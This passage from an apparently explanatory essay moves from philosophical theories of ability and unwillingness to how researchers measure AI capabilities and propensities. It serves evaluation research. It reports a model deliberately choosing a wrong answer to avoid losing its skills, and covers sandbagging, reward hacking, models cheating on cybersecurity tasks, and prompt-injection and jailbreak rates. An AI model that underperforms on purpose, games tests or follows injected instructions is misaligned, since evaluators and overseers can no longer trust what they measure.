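In 1988, though, the logician Mark Brown proposed changing the definition so that an ability involves a set of situations instead of one. Suppose that the player has the option of throwing at the board. The dart lands in the top half in some of the situations that might result, and in the bottom half in others. It hits the board in all of them, so she can hit the board. None of her options puts the dart in the top half in every situation that might result, so she can't hit the top half. Brown's definition fits Kenny's judgments, although Mandelkern,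 as we saw, doubts the judgments themselves.

On the simple version of the theory, an examiner needs to find only one permitted situation in which the person does the thing. On Brown's version, the examiner needs to find an option that reliably leads to it. On both versions, the effect of unwillingness depends on which facts C holds fixed. Imagine a native Finnish speaker who has sworn never to speak Finnish again. He can speak it relative to his larynx and upbringing, but not relative to those facts together with his determination to keep the oath. An examiner who holds the oath fixed will report that he can't speak Finnish, which gives no information about his command of the language. An examiner who leaves the oath out has to work out what he would do without it, and may have no way of observing that.

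### Packed glass

Philosophers once analyzed fragility the way Moore analyzed ability. They said a glass is fragile if it would break if struck. This fails for a glass packed in styrofoam, which is fragile but would survive the blow. The packing masks the disposition, which means it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. The definition also fails for a glass that is fragile now but would turn to steel just before anything struck it. Philosophers call something a fink if it removes a disposition under the conditions that would otherwise reveal it. A more practical example is a safety device that cuts the current in a live wire as soon as anybody touches it.

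Finks can work in the opposite direction, as when a device makes a dead wire live at the first touch. A concrete block wired to a bomb that goes off when the block is struck would break if struck, though concrete isn't fragile. In all these cases we judge by the thing's own make-up, but whether the conditional is true also depends on the thing's surroundings.

In the 2000s Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara used these cases to defend Moore's idea. They reasoned that since the simple conditional fails even for a wine glass, its failure for abilities does not set them apart, and abilities may simply be dispositions of a certain kind. On Fara's version, a person can do something in given circumstances when she is disposed to do it if she tries in those circumstances. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* matches both of the old counterexamples to the glass and wire cases. When a gust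 of wind carries a good golfer's putt off line, the wind masks his ability, as the styrofoam masks the fragility of the glass. Lehrer's man is like the dead wire that would go live at a touch, because he lacks the ability and would acquire it only when he tried.

Under Vihvelin's more elaborate definition, someone has the ability to do X if she has an intrinsic property B such that, if she chose or tried to do X and kept B for long enough, her trying and B would together cause her to do X. The condition that she keeps B deals with finks by excluding cases like the glass that turns to steel before the blow.

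This works well for the handstand on a rocking boat, but Vetter and Jaster argue that it doesn't work for averted attempts. Fara answers these cases by saying that nothing can have a disposition to react to conditions it cannot be in. He says that a rubber ball nailed to the wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped, because nobody can drop it. By the same principle, Betty, who can't try to raise her arm, has no disposition to raise it when she tries. Randolph Clarke objects that the principle gives absurd results, since salt would stop being soluble once sealed in an unbreakable jar.

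Vihvelin distinguishes two comas Betty might be in. In one, the damage destroys the mechanism that turns her attempts into movements, and she is simply unable to raise her arm. In the other, the mechanism is intact but she can't make the attempt. Vihvelin says we may describe Betty in the second case as able to raise her arm but unable to try or, speaking more loosely, as unable to raise it. She is unable in the looser sense because she lacks some of the other dispositions that go into acting, such as forming intentions in response to her desires and beliefs.

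Vetter and Jaster reply with the example of a coma that blocks all of Betty's mental states but damages nothing. The mechanisms that would take her from one thought to the next still work, but she has no thoughts for them to work on. She keeps every disposition that Vihvelin might list, yet there is a very good sense in which she can't add 279 and 315 in her head. Vetter and Jaster conclude that a disposition needs only a mechanism that would respond to the right input, whereas an agent with an ability, in at least one important sense of the word, must also be able to supply that input.

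Trying raises a different problem, because people often exercise abilities without trying to. Vetter's examples include scratching one's nose while thinking about something else and making the small movements that keep a bicycle upright on a wet road. Some things go better without trying, and others, such as playing absent-mindedly with one's jewellery, can't be done by trying. A poet may make no progress for months and then think of the whole poem over lunch. An examiner who told her to write a great poem by noon would probably misjudge her ability.

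We can test for a disposition such as fragility by unpacking a glass and striking it. We can also examine what the glass is made of, since its fragility depends mostly on that. Vihvelin's B suggests that, at least in principle, we could examine people in the same way. If we knew which property made someone able to play the cello, we could look for that property without needing her to play.

A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, but the packing protects it when it is struck. A person who doesn't want to play usually never tries, so she is more like a glass in a locked cabinet, which is fragile but never struck. Someone who tries and loses her nerve halfway through is closer to the packed glass. In either case the dispositional theory gives us reason to say that she still has the ability, but only if we have already decided that her reluctance is like the packaging and not part of what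 she is made of. That is easy to decide for a passing mood but not for a phobia. Clarke argues that if something would stop me if I tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to do the thing, whatever underlying competence I have.

### How often it works

The dispositional theory also has trouble with abilities that people rarely exercise successfully. Usain Bolt had the ability to run 100 metres in a world-record 9.58 seconds, but he almost always failed when he tried. By contrast, an object that hardly ever breaks when struck isn't fragile. Vetter and Jaster therefore argue that an ability can require much less reliability than a disposition does.

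An older idea, which goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is that an ability is a disposition to do something well when one does it at all. This sounds right for playing the piano, but it would also give Usain Bolt the ability to run 100 metres in five seconds, which no human being has. If he did run that time, he would do so successfully, because there is no unsuccessful way of doing it.

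Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, proposes instead that having an ability means succeeding often enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, an agent can do A if she does it in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The required share varies with the context. One success in a hundred may be enough for setting a world record but is far too few for performing surgery. The missed putt is no longer a problem, since one miss hardly changes the share. Nor is a gust of wind or a rocking boat, provided that most of the relevant situations are calmer.

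Of all these theories, Jaster's comes closest to how people measure skill. Under it, an examiner repeats the trial under varied conditions and counts successes, but includes only the trials in which the person intends to succeed. Suppose a music teacher asks a violinist to play a hard passage on twenty evenings. She declines on fifteen and plays on the other five, getting it right four times. Her success rate is 80%, because she had no intention of playing on the evenings when she declined. If the teacher counts those evenings as failures, the rate falls to 20%. If she instead plays badly on purpose on those evenings so that he will stop asking, he will also arrive at 20%, even though he has done everything correctly as far as he can see.

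If she declines on all twenty evenings, the rate is zero out of zero, which is undefined. The theory has a similar problem with Lehrer's man. If there is no relevant situation in which he intends to take a red sweet, there are no cases from which to calculate his share of successes. Jaster deals with this by requiring that such situations exist, so that people who could never form the intention don't count as able. This gives the right answer for someone with a phobia, but it also means that the theory has to specify which situations are relevant, and in particular whether they include one in which a person's deepest aversion has disappeared.

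Counting successes may also miss how people exercise an ability. Mayr and Vetter argue in *Adaptive abilities* that people exercise abilities by adapting to the situation as they go, that this distinguishes abilities from other powers, and that theories built on success alone have neglected it.

### "I can do no other"

In April 1521 Martin Luther, the German monk whose writings set off the Reformation, stood before the emperor at Worms and refused to take back his books. According to tradition, he said "Here I stand, I can do no other", though he may never have spoken those words. He had a voice, he knew the words of a recantation, and the emperor was waiting to hear it, so by the definitions above he had both the general and the specific ability to recant. Only his will stood in the way, which raises the question of whether it is an exaggeration to say that he couldn't.

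Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher of the will, thought that Luther knew he had the capacity to recant but could not muster the will to do it. Frankfurt called this condition volitional necessity. He contrasts Luther with an addict who wants to be free of his craving but gives in to it anyway. Unlike the addict, Luther is on the side of whatever constrains him, since he is unwilling to recant and also unwilling to become a person who would. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a mother decides after long thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the moment comes, she finds that she can't go through with it. She hasn't found any new reason against it, but has come up against a limit in herself that she didn't know was there.

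The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams called this kind of limit moral incapacity. For him, "I can't" is often what a person concludes after thinking over what an action would involve. With an ordinary incapacity, such as being unable to lift a boulder, I would fail if I tried, and I won't do it by accident either. If I can't betray a friend, the reason isn't that I would botch it, and I might well betray him unknowingly, by chatting to somebody I didn't realise was an informer. Williams still held that this is a real incapacity, one that belongs to a person's character and that people who know him can rely on.

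The best argument for taking "cannot" literally compares Luther to a man with a spider phobia. Nearly everybody in this debate accepts that the man can't touch a spider, and objects to the conditional analysis because it implies that he can. He is unable because he can't bring himself to try, and Luther can't bring himself to try to recant either. Unlike the man, Luther approves of his limit, but approving of a limit doesn't remove it. If the man came to be glad of his phobia, he would be no more able to touch spiders than before. So if he is unable, Luther seems to be unable too.

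David Estlund, a political philosopher, argues for the opposite answer. Some people reject demanding theories of justice because human beings are too selfish to live up to them. Estlund replies that this shows only that people won't live up to them, however certain that may be. It is extremely unlikely that he will dance like a chicken in the middle of a lecture, but he could do it easily. His criterion is roughly that someone can do a thing if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Selfish people meet this criterion. If they didn't, a man could escape a duty by caring so little about others that he couldn't bring himself to perform it. Estlund adds that it makes no difference if everybody else is just as selfish.

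This is a strong argument about excuses, but it has a weakness as an argument about ability. Estlund's criterion derives from the conditional analysis, and Lehrer's man meets it as easily as the selfish man does. Anyone who keeps the criterion must either accept that phobics are able to do what they dread or find a relevant difference between a phobia and a settled refusal.

One candidate is how each of them responds to reasons. Luther said at Worms that he would not recant unless Scripture or plain reason convinced him that he was wrong, so a good enough argument would have changed what he "could" do. No argument will move a paralysed arm, and arguments do little for a phobia, since many phobics already agree that the spider is harmless. On this view, a person is unwilling if they would act differently had they judged differently, and unable if they are stuck whatever they judge. Luther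 is then unwilling, and so is the selfish man if good reasons could still move him. Frankfurt's mother is unable, like the phobic, because she judged in favour of the adoption and still couldn't go through with it. Some people will object to grouping her with the phobic, since love for her child stopped her, not an illness.

A person's own sense that they can do something doesn't settle whether they can. Sidgwick reports in *Methods of Ethics* that when he is deliberating, he finds it impossible not to think that he can choose the reasonable course if only his own desires and habits stand in the way, however regularly he has given in to them before. That is a reason for him not to say "I can't" while he is making up his mind, but it is weak evidence that he can, because the mother presumably felt the same until the moment came.

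Another response is to distinguish two kinds of ability, one that takes account of a person's psychology and one that ignores it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resists this as a defence of the conditional analysis, because our ordinary notion of ability seems to include both. That is a fair point about the ordinary word, but the distinction is still useful because people use "cannot" for different purposes. "He cannot recant" was about as reliable as "he cannot fly" for predicting what Luther would do the next morning with his convictions intact, but it was no guide to what he would do if they changed. If somebody had persuaded him overnight, he could have recanted at breakfast, whereas Lewis, however eager he became, would have needed years of lessons before he spoke Finnish.

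## Capability and propensity defined for AI models

Theories of human ability rely on concepts such as trying and intending, and it isn't obvious what either would mean for a language model. Some researchers have adapted these theories to AI anyway, and others have started from how scientists measure properties like fragility. The resulting definitions are exact enough to apply to the 300 break-in runs, but they lead to different recommendations for what to do when a model refuses.

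### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone does with it on a particular occasion. The terms are the linguist Noam Chomsky's. A student may fail an exam out of nerves despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing any of it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, reword the distinction so that it doesn't assume a model knows anything. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

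Some critics complain that researchers apply the distinction between what a language model can do and what it does in one direction only. When a model does well, researchers ask whether it memorised the answers, but when it does badly, they conclude that it lacks the capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that the result of a single test can neither establish a capacity nor prove that it is absent.

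A model may fail because of something the test was never meant to measure. Hu and Frank found that models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. In another study, models seemed worse than people at handling deeply nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions and training. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also mention the mirror test, in which researchers conclude that an animal recognises itself if it removes a mark from its body. An animal that leaves the mark alone may recognise itself but not care about the mark.

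That animal resembles a model that could break into the server but won't. To call the model competent, we need to know which conditions are ideal, and the definition of competence doesn't specify them. For a break-in, they could include a better prompt, more time or a reason to break in.

### Succeeding whenever it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the conditional analysis of ability, on which being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. They define a language model as only its architecture and weights. They treat the prompt, the procedure for choosing each word and any content filter as background conditions, which testers can change without changing the model.

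In their view, most practitioners assume that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. But a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. If testers always put the answer in the prompt, any model that can repeat a number will seem able to add. The same thing happens less obviously in real benchmarks. The language model BERT did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using three shortcuts, one of which was to assume that a sentence follows from another if they share many words.

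To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across instances of the task whenever it tries. They use "trying" as shorthand for producing output that is best explained as directed at the task, and they take no position on whether a model really tries.

They also propose a practical test, in which an output counts as directed at the task if it changes when testers alter something that matters to the task and stays the same when they alter something that doesn't. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the answer should change when testers replace 23 with 24, but stay 57 when they ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model that was told to output 57 will still say 57 after the change to 24, so it isn't trying to add. Nor is a model that was told to pick a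 random number between 50 and 60, since it will probably give a different answer when the question is reworded.

An output can pass this test and still be wrong, because trying doesn't guarantee success. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that in translation, almost any change to the text changes the task, so testers may have no irrelevant changes to make. They also acknowledge that the test can't distinguish between two activities that always produce the same behaviour. They conclude that testers may sometimes have to examine what happens inside the model.

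The full protocol has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many instances of it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Run the model on every instance.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and throw away those that are not.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the instances that remain, conclude that it is able to do the task. If there is no such set, conclude that it is not able.

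### The 300 runs under the protocol

Suppose the model refused in 240 of the 300 runs and worked on the server in the other 60 without getting the records. To check whether those 60 runs were attempts to get the records, the researchers could move the records to another machine, which should change the model's commands, and then reword the request, which should not change its approach. If all 60 pass, the researchers report no successes in 60 attempts and exclude the 240 refusals, because refusals don't count for or against the model's ability.

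If the model had refused every time, there would be no attempts to assess. The definition, read literally, would then be trivially satisfied, because the model would never have tried and failed. Harding and Sharadin don't treat such a model as able. They say the evidence is more reliable the more often a model tries, and advise caution about any claim that rests on a narrow range of attempts.

The 60 failures don't justify "not able" either. The program is "not able" only if no set of background conditions would bring reliable success, and the researchers have tried just one set. They could vary the wording, the tools, the time limit and the way the program picks words, but there are more combinations than anyone could run, so in practice they will try only a few.

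If capability required reliable success, a model that copies the records once in a hundred attempts would also count as unable to copy them. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by letting the required reliability depend on the capability. They note that for something like hate speech, any situation in which the model produces it may be a concern.

Techniques that change a model's behaviour differ in which factor of P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) they affect. Putting worked examples in a prompt helps get the model to attempt the intended task. Asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success when it does. Safety training based on people's preferences mostly makes harmful attempts rarer and leaves the underlying skill intact. Part of the evidence for this is how easily jailbreaks and small amounts of fine-tuning undo the training's effects.

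If safety training worked perfectly, no prompt would get the model to try a harmful task. We might then want to say that the model had lost the ability, but it could still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Lehrer's man with the red sweets raises the same problem, and Harding and Sharadin suggest adopting the solution from Mandelkern and colleagues, which also requires the action to be practically available. For a language model, they would measure availability by the probability that it performs the action. But a very unwilling model would then count as less able just because it is unwilling, which would begin to erase the distinction between ability and willingness.

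### A model that fails on purpose

Suppose a model hides its ability to add by always giving an answer that is one too high. Asked for 23 + 34, it answers 58. Testers change 23 to 24, and it answers 59. They reword the original question, and it answers 58 again. It therefore passes the test for trying to add, and because its sums are always wrong, the protocol classifies it as unable to add. Yet it has to work out the right answer to miss it by one every time.

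The underlying definition handles this case better than the test does. The best explanation of the answers 58 and 59 is that the model is giving one more than the sum, so its output isn't directed at the correct sum. To tell the two apart, testers need to change the input in a way that affects them differently. If the model is underperforming because of a threat in the prompt, they could remove the threat. If the answer then went back to 57, it would have changed for a reason unrelated to arithmetic, so the original answer would fail the test and the testers would discard it. But testers may not know what motivates the model, so they may not think to remove the threat.

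*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, a prompt implying that it would lose its arithmetic skills if it gave three correct answers. Asked for 385 + 898 with four options, it wrote that the sum was 1283, then that it had to select an incorrect answer, and chose 1265. When the researchers replaced this written reasoning, the model chose the right answer. The reasoning showed that the model could add, which someone who saw only the chosen option would not have known.

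A model that sandbags during a break-in could likewise respond to every relevant change and still stop one step before reaching the records, so all 60 failures in the example might be deliberate.

*Propensities Please* avoids the problem by checking the model's ability beforehand. The researchers gave a model a motive to do badly on a harmless test and counted only questions it had already answered correctly without that motive, so a large drop in its score was unlikely to come from a lack of skill. This method works if testers can first get the model to perform at its best, which is difficult when the task is dangerous.

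A model may also try half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the capabilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them, using noisy measurements that it could repeat. If picking at random gives a 14 cm tower and careful measuring would give 18 cm, a model that builds a 16 cm tower scores 2/4, or 0.5, for goal-directedness. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. To estimate what each model could achieve by fully using its abilities, the researchers tested it on the separate parts of the task, so a model that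 also held back on those parts would look fully goal-directed.

### Difficulty and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues do without the notion of trying. For them, capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, and we measure a disposition by changing the circumstances and seeing how the probability of the behaviour changes. They write this probability as:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, π stands for the features of the situation and θ stands for the system's own properties. For a glass, v is breaking, π includes the force of the blow, and θ includes the material. To measure a glass's fragility, we keep the kind of glass fixed, vary the force and record how often it breaks.

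Capabilities and propensities depend on different parts of π. A capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of the task. In the break-in, these might include how many software flaws the model has to exploit in sequence and how new the flaws are. A propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the request sounds justified, whether the user appears malicious and whether anyone seems to be watching. All of these were the same in the 300 runs, so the runs give the probability for only one combination of difficulty and incentives and don't show how it changes with either.

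Voudouris and colleagues object to reading a single benchmark score as a capability. They imagine people with no theory of heat who try to measure the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in a piece of chocolate, their hands and several tubes of unknown liquids. Five of these eight indicators respond, so they report a temperature of 62.5%. The score goes up when the tea gets hotter, but it also depends on which indicators they happened to have. Similarly, we can't tell from a score of 62.5% on a set of mathematics problems whether the model fails on long calculations, large numbers or something else. Voudouris and colleagues instead propose varying the number of steps and digits to find where the model starts to fail.

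A model that refuses a task because of its incentives may have a success rate of zero at every level of difficulty. A model that lacked the skill would usually manage the easiest versions, so a success rate of zero on every version suggests a cause other than difficulty, perhaps a refusal or a missing tool. But a model could hide its skill by doing the easy versions and deliberately failing the hard ones.

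Demands and incentives are also harder to separate in practice. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short statements in front of ordinary tasks. One statement was that the task was probably too difficult for the model and that there was no point in trying hard. Another model rated the resulting answers lower for both effort and quality than answers to the same tasks without the statement. Statements meant to motivate, such as a promised $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. The tasks were equally hard throughout, so an evaluator who didn't know about the discouraging statement would have underestimated what the models could do. The experiment used older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer ones may react less.

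Voudouris and colleagues treat a model behind a safety filter as a different system from the bare model, just as a glass in a protective box is a different system from the glass alone, so testers have to say which one they measured. Harding and Sharadin similarly say that a perfect filter masks the model's general ability and removes only its ability to cause the harm in that deployment. It is even harder to say whose disposition is being measured in experiments where people attempt something dangerous with an AI system's help, because the result also depends on the people's skill, motivation and knowledge of jailbreaks.

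### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

Evaluators can't ask a model to build a biological weapon to see whether it succeeds. Voudouris and colleagues propose testing the model on harmless tasks that have the same structure as the dangerous one, measuring how its success changes with difficulty, and extrapolating to the dangerous task. Engineers do something similar when they estimate the strength of a material from how it behaves under safe loads.

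The logistic curve, a standard tool from educational testing, gives one way to extrapolate. In Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, it has this form:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

In this formula, *θ* is a single number for the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task on the same scale, and *a* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time.

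Suppose a model attempts harmless hacking puzzles whose difficulty is the number of flaws it must exploit in sequence. It succeeds 94% of the time with two flaws, 80% with four and 50% with six. These results fit a curve with θ = 6 and a = 0.69. If copying the real customer records requires exploiting twelve flaws, then a(θ − b) is 0.69 × (6 − 12) = −4.14, and the predicted chance of success is about 1.6%.

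The prediction assumes that the number of flaws determines how hard the task is. If the puzzles were hard because the flaws were unfamiliar, a real server with twelve well-known flaws might be easy. The real job may also require a skill that the puzzles never tested, such as avoiding detection. Voudouris and colleagues say that the main scientific challenge is finding a scale that fits both the harmless and the dangerous tasks, and that nobody yet knows which features of a cybersecurity task determine how well a model does. Their examples are illustrations, not measurements of any system. Such a scale would help detect unwillingness, because a model has less reason to refuse or sandbag on a harmless puzzle.

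### Too much and too little

On the logistic curve, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a tendency can lead to a bad choice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance is the best choice. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. In this example, a model does well if its aversion to risk is between about −3 and 1, on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution.

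They describe this with a two-sided curve. With l and u as the lower and upper limits of the suitable range, and r as half its width, the formula is:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)², where a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

Now θ is the model's position on the tendency's scale. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 100% in the middle of the range, and the adjustment to a keeps it near 50% at the limits. For the bet, l = −3, u = 1 and r = 2. If a = 1, then a′ is about 1.65. A model with a risk aversion of 2 is slightly too cautious, and its chance of choosing correctly is σ(8.25) × σ(−1.65) / σ(3.3)², or about 17%, compared with 100% at −1, the middle of the range. Without an upper limit, a model can't have too much of the tendency, and the formula becomes the ordinary curve for capabilities.

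The width of the range depends on how much the model would lose by following its preference. If a model that prefers red has to choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101, even a slight preference will lead it to the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models on four tendencies: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond their knowledge. They used prompts to push each model towards either extreme, and in most cases the estimated tendency shifted closely in line with the prompts. Some models resisted, including GPT-4o on introversion. Without any push, Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks, with an estimated risk aversion of −2.79.

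They then trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right. One used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, and another also used ratings for the propensities. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance of ranking a question the model got right above one it got wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. On a set of 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding all four propensities raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.693 for models given a neutral prompt.

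On six existing benchmarks, including law school and college admission tests, adding propensities helped more when the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it hadn't seen. The score then improved by 0.019, with gains for ten of twelve models. When the classifier had seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the improvement was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Safety evaluators most need help with unfamiliar tasks, but even there the improvement was small. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so these results don't show that the method can predict whether a model will do something harmful.

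*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, from October 2026, extends the approach to 28 propensities in five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. Several matter for safety, such as the need for power and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The paper provides 8,376 multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4o, each with a range of levels of a tendency that should lead to the right answer. GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, then chose its own ranges without seeing the originals. The two sets of ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of questions, and on 83.2% both ends of the range were within one level on a seven-level scale. Agreement was weakest for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), where only 54.4% were that close.

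This check shows that the two models read the scales in roughly the same way, but both could be misreading them. The battery has not yet been used to estimate any AI system's propensities, and its questions are much simpler than the situations an agent faces. In one example from its scales, an AI system that runs a power grid has the stated goal of survival, and it can either survive a surge by sharing capacity with its neighbour or stay independent and be destroyed. A model can easily pick the sensible answer there and still behave differently when it has real tools and a long task.

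### What each account makes of a refusal

The three accounts are not fully independent, because José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher in Valencia, is an author of the dispositional paper, the paper on two-sided curves, and the battery. The accounts still define capability and propensity differently. The entries below for refusals and deliberate failures come from applying each definition to the break-in.

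| | Harding and Sharadin | Voudouris and colleagues | Romero-Alvarado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Reliable success, under some conditions, whenever the model tries | How the chance of success changes with difficulty | Position on a scale of ability |
| Propensity | How readily the model tries | How the chance of a behaviour changes with incentives | Position on a scale of a tendency |
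| Refusal | Discarded | Possible effect of incentives | Failed question |
| Deliberate failure | Can pass as a genuine attempt | Visible if testers vary the incentive behind it | Failed question |

Harding and Sharadin's treatment of refusals is the safest basis for claiming that a model cannot do something, because it does not count the 240 refusals as failures. A capability curve fitted to all 300 runs would, and so would put the model's ability far too low. Discarding the refusals still leaves 60 failures, though, and some of those may be deliberate. Voudouris and colleagues' approach suggests testing for this by keeping the break-in equally difficult and changing the reasons for doing it. If the model starts to succeed when the prompt describes the server as a training exercise, it already had the skill.

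## Trials in which the harmful act never occurs

Evaluators often have little more than a count, such as 300 runs without harm. This count is much better evidence of how often the model does the harm under the test conditions than of whether it can do it.

### The rule of three

Suppose the model copies the records with the same probability p in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it never copies them in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, we ask which p would leave a 5% chance of one:

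(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 runs the limit is about 1%.

This is a 95% upper limit, meaning that a model with a rate above 1% would get through 300 runs without harm less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but that can't be established from these runs. If customers then use the model a million times in similar ways, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 break-ins. The 300 clean runs also wouldn't rule out either the capable but unwilling model or the incapable but willing one, because each has a 0.9% chance of harm per run, just inside the limit. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the researchers would need three million clean runs, which isn't feasible when each run takes an agent several hours.

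The limit applies only to how often the model acts harmfully under the tested conditions. It does not show that the model is unable to do so, and it does not cover uses that differ from the test. A model might never break in when the request is calm but do so half the time when the user adds a desperate deadline. If 2% of real requests include such a deadline, a million uses would produce 10,000 break-ins, even though the model's true rate on calm requests is zero.

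A record with no observed harm may also mean that harm went undetected. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found in July 2026 that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks. AISI treated these figures as lower bounds because the language model that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases. If a monitor catches only half of the harmful runs, 300 runs without an alarm put the upper limit on their true rate at 2% instead of 1%.

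### Updating a belief about ability

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a clean result should move someone towards believing that the model can't do the harm. Let b be the probability of incapacity before the test, and q the probability that a capable model would do no harm in it. An incapable model is certain to do none. After a clean result, the probability of incapacity is:

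b / (b + (1 − b) × q)

If researchers think a model is equally likely to be capable or incapable, and it copies no records in a single run, how much they should update depends on q, the probability that a capable model would also copy none. If a capable model would refuse 95% of the time and otherwise succeed, q is 0.95, and the probability of incapacity rises from 50% to 51%. If a capable model would succeed 90% of the time, q is 0.1, and the probability of incapacity rises to 91%. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the researchers need other evidence to estimate q.

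| Chance that a capable model does no harm | Probability of incapacity, from 50% | Probability of incapacity, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% |

The last column might suit a new model whose predecessor could already do the task. In that case, even if the new model fails a test that a capable model would fail only one time in ten, it remains largely unclear whether it can do the task.

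How much repetition adds depends on what the 95% means. If a capable model has an independent 95% chance of doing no harm on each run, it would do no harm in all 300 runs only about twice in ten million times, so a clean record would be nearly conclusive evidence that the model lacks the capability. But the 95% may instead express the researchers' own uncertainty, for example if they think it 95% likely that developers would have trained a capable model to refuse this request every time. In that case 300 runs provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 51%. Researchers who can't tell which case they are in will usually learn more from 30 runs in each of ten settings than from 300 runs in one.

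### How far rates move

Small changes in setting can greatly change how a model behaves. In PropensityBench, renaming a tool or adding some pressure made models choose the harmful option far more often.

Models also differ widely within one setting. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that rates over 25 scenarios ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker also includes attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed such instructions in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, and that rate applies only to that number of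 attacks. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a rate measured on a user's first request would be too low for a persistent user.

Gray Swan wants the rate of reward hacking to be very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, as it is quoted saying in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent met 50 opportunities a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, it would cheat at least once on about one day in three. At the 4.1% that Gray Swan measured for Claude Fable 5.2, it would cheat about twice a day.

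A count of harmful outputs also misses how close a model came to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a model will respond harmfully to each prompt, even when that probability is far too small to show up in a few tries. Most prompts have negligible probabilities, and a few have larger ones. The largest probability in a sample grows predictably with the size of the sample, so a trend fitted to the highest values in a small sample can forecast the largest value in a much bigger one. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst in 100,000 should have a chance of about one in 1,000.

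Jones and colleagues could forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Their method improves greatly on the rule of three, but it still assumes that later queries resemble earlier ones. It is also much easier to apply to a short answer than to an agent that works for hours and may cause the same harm in many ways.

### The attack on a real software project

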